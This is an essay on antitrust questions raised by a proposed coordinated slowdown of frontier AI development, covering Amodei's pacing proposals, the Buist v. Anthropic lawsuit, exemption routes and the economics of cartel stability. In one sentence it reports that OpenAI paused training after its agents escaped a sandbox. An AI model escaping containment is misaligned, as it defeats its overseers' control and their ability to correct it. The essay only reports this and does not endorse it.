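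In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on about 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training, and that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he also wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

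Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He didn't expect to need a waiver and cited the airlines' practice, as reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

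On the same day, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect them from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting their sincerity. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, declined to prejudge the question.

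On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly and that this reduced the value of subscriptions. It seeks triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and it doesn't need to under *Professional Engineers*.

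The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is whether the companies agreed to slow down. Companies can praise one another's proposals without committing to anything, and they can discuss safety without agreeing to limit their speed. Anthropic also replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with the stronger Fable 5.2 within about three months, so any slowdown was hard to see from outside. Anthropic might have released the new model sooner without an agreement, but the plaintiffs would have to prove that.

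The complaint uses Amodei's comment about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If that argument succeeds, executives will have a reason to say less in public about cooperating on safety.

The plaintiffs don't object to developers asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their competitors. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development, but they would risk antitrust liability if they agreed on a limit themselves. A developer can also pause on its own initiative, because Section 1 doesn't apply to decisions a company makes alone. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second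 time after its agents had escaped another sandbox.

### The White House and the exemption request

The White House accord of 29 September includes a promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

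The president's signature gives the companies little legal protection. When oil companies argued in 1940 that federal officials had known of and tacitly approved their scheme to raise petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that such approval did not make them immune. Regular meetings on testing methods would probably be lawful even without the accord, but the accord would be a poor defence if the companies used the meetings to agree on release dates.

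By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" accuses the companies of trying to keep competitors out.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. A statute would solve most of the antitrust problem, but John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had said in September that passing anything soon would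 be difficult.

### Who needs an exemption?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can proceed under a different structure. Their suspicion has some basis, because developers can share incident reports and agree on tests without a broad exemption, and a slowdown would benefit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing. Amodei said pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a benefit that cartels also offer their members.

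Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust rules on safety cooperation in 2024, when it was far from leading the market. The legal risk of an agreed pause is real, as the lawsuit shows. A company can want protection from that risk and also want to stay ahead, so the companies' motives can't settle whether an exemption is wise. The terms matter more, including who can join, what triggers a pause and who can end it.

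Felstead's proposals are narrower than the broad exemption. Congress could amend the joint research law to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also exempt the exchange of information about frontier AI risks, as it did for cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and they have since opened a joint inquiry on the subject. Ferguson opposed the withdrawal when he was a commissioner, so he may be more open to guidelines than to an exemption.

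Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected that officials have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for other benefits. Several recommended the Justice Department's business review letters, which tell companies whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't publish a count of the answers, so they don't amount to a survey of the profession.

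Guidance would work well for incident reports and joint testing, where the companies would probably win in court and mainly need reassurance. It would do much less for a pause. A business review letter doesn't bind consumers or state attorneys general, so it couldn't have prevented *Buist*, but a statute could have. Congress could keep the statute narrow by requiring an official to approve each pause and publish the reasons, and by making each pause expire after, say, 90 days.

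Another possible route is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements made under government supervision. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Congress wrote the provision to help with national defence, so opponents would dispute whether it covers an agreement to develop a product more slowly. This route would at least provide the government mediation that Amodei requested.

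### How structure affects a slowdown

An agreement is easier to keep when few companies take part. Consider the textbook model of a cartel, in which *N* equal companies share a profit of 1 each period. A company that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, keeping the agreement is worth (1/N)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 1. Nobody cheats if:

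δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

For an agreement among four companies to hold, each must value next period's dollar at 75 cents or more. With ten companies, the minimum is 90 cents. A period is the time it takes the others to notice cheating, so faster detection makes an agreement more stable. AI developers probably face more temptation to cheat than this, because a company that cheats might gain a lead its rivals can never close.

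Horizontal concentration therefore makes a pause easier to maintain but a cartel more harmful. If four of ten equally good developers slow down, customers can switch to the other six, but if the only four developers at the frontier all slow down, customers have no equally good alternative. Before the agencies withdrew their guidelines, they usually left a research collaboration alone if at least three comparable research efforts continued outside it. A pause that met this test would achieve very little, because at least three frontier developers would keep going.

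Vertical separation mainly affects verification and cost. A separate cloud company could confirm that Anthropic had stopped a large training run, while embedded evaluators or inspectors would have to check Google from inside. But Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, and verifying Anthropic's pause would give Google a detailed view of a competitor's work. To avoid this, an independent auditor could collect the data from every supplier and report only whether each developer had complied.

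A supplier, such as a cloud company, that organised the pause among rival developers could also face an antitrust claim. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had broken the law by coordinating publishers' e-book prices, even though Apple sold books rather than publishing them. A supplier can usually refuse a customer on its own, but several that agreed to cut off a developer for breaking the pause could be accused of a group boycott.

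Pausing would probably cost a modular developer more than an integrated one. Anthropic would still have to pay for its cloud commitments, although it could use many of the machines to serve customers. Google could move its chips to its search engine and other products. SpaceX could stay out of the pause, end its contracts with Anthropic and train its own models on the chips Anthropic had been renting.

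Open-weight developers could undermine a pause even without more chips. Moonshot is only a few months behind, so a six-month pause by American developers could let it overtake them. Its progress might slow, though, if it relies on imitating American models or lacks the chips to go further. Amodei wants to seek cooperation with China while keeping export controls on chips. The government imposes those controls, so chip makers can refuse a sale under them without any agreement among themselves.
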